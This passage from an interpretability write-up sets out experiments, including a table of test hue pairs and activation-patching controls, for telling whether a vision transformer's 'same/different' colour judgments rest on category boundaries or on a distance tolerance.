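Even then, the network might be comparing categories or applying a fixed tolerance to a graded distance. Suppose hues run from 0 to 100 and the verdict for a left object at 30 changes when the right one passes 50. That could be a boundary between two categories at 50 or a tolerance of 20. Pairs elsewhere on the scale separate the two:

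| Hues | Boundary at 50 | Tolerance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | "same" | "different" |
| 45 and 55 | "different" | "same" |

The network might also output "different" only because it cannot compare an unfamiliar hue. A control for this patches the same intermediate hue into both objects, keeping the distance between them at zero. If the probability of "same" stays near 1, the original curve reflects distance. If it drops halfway between red and blue, the comparison depends on familiar values. This may well happen in the ViTs studied by Lepori and colleagues, which compared made-up colours best when these were built from real ones.

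Finally, the investigator can render squares in the intermediate hues and run them through the network without a patch. If the rendered squares give a smooth curve and the patched ones give a step, the step comes from the patch. If both give a step, activations in later layers can show where it arises. In a network that sorts colours into categories before comparing them, the representation of the right object's colour should jump from one cluster to another as the hue changes. If that representation changes smoothly up to the layer that makes the comparison, the threshold arises in the comparison.
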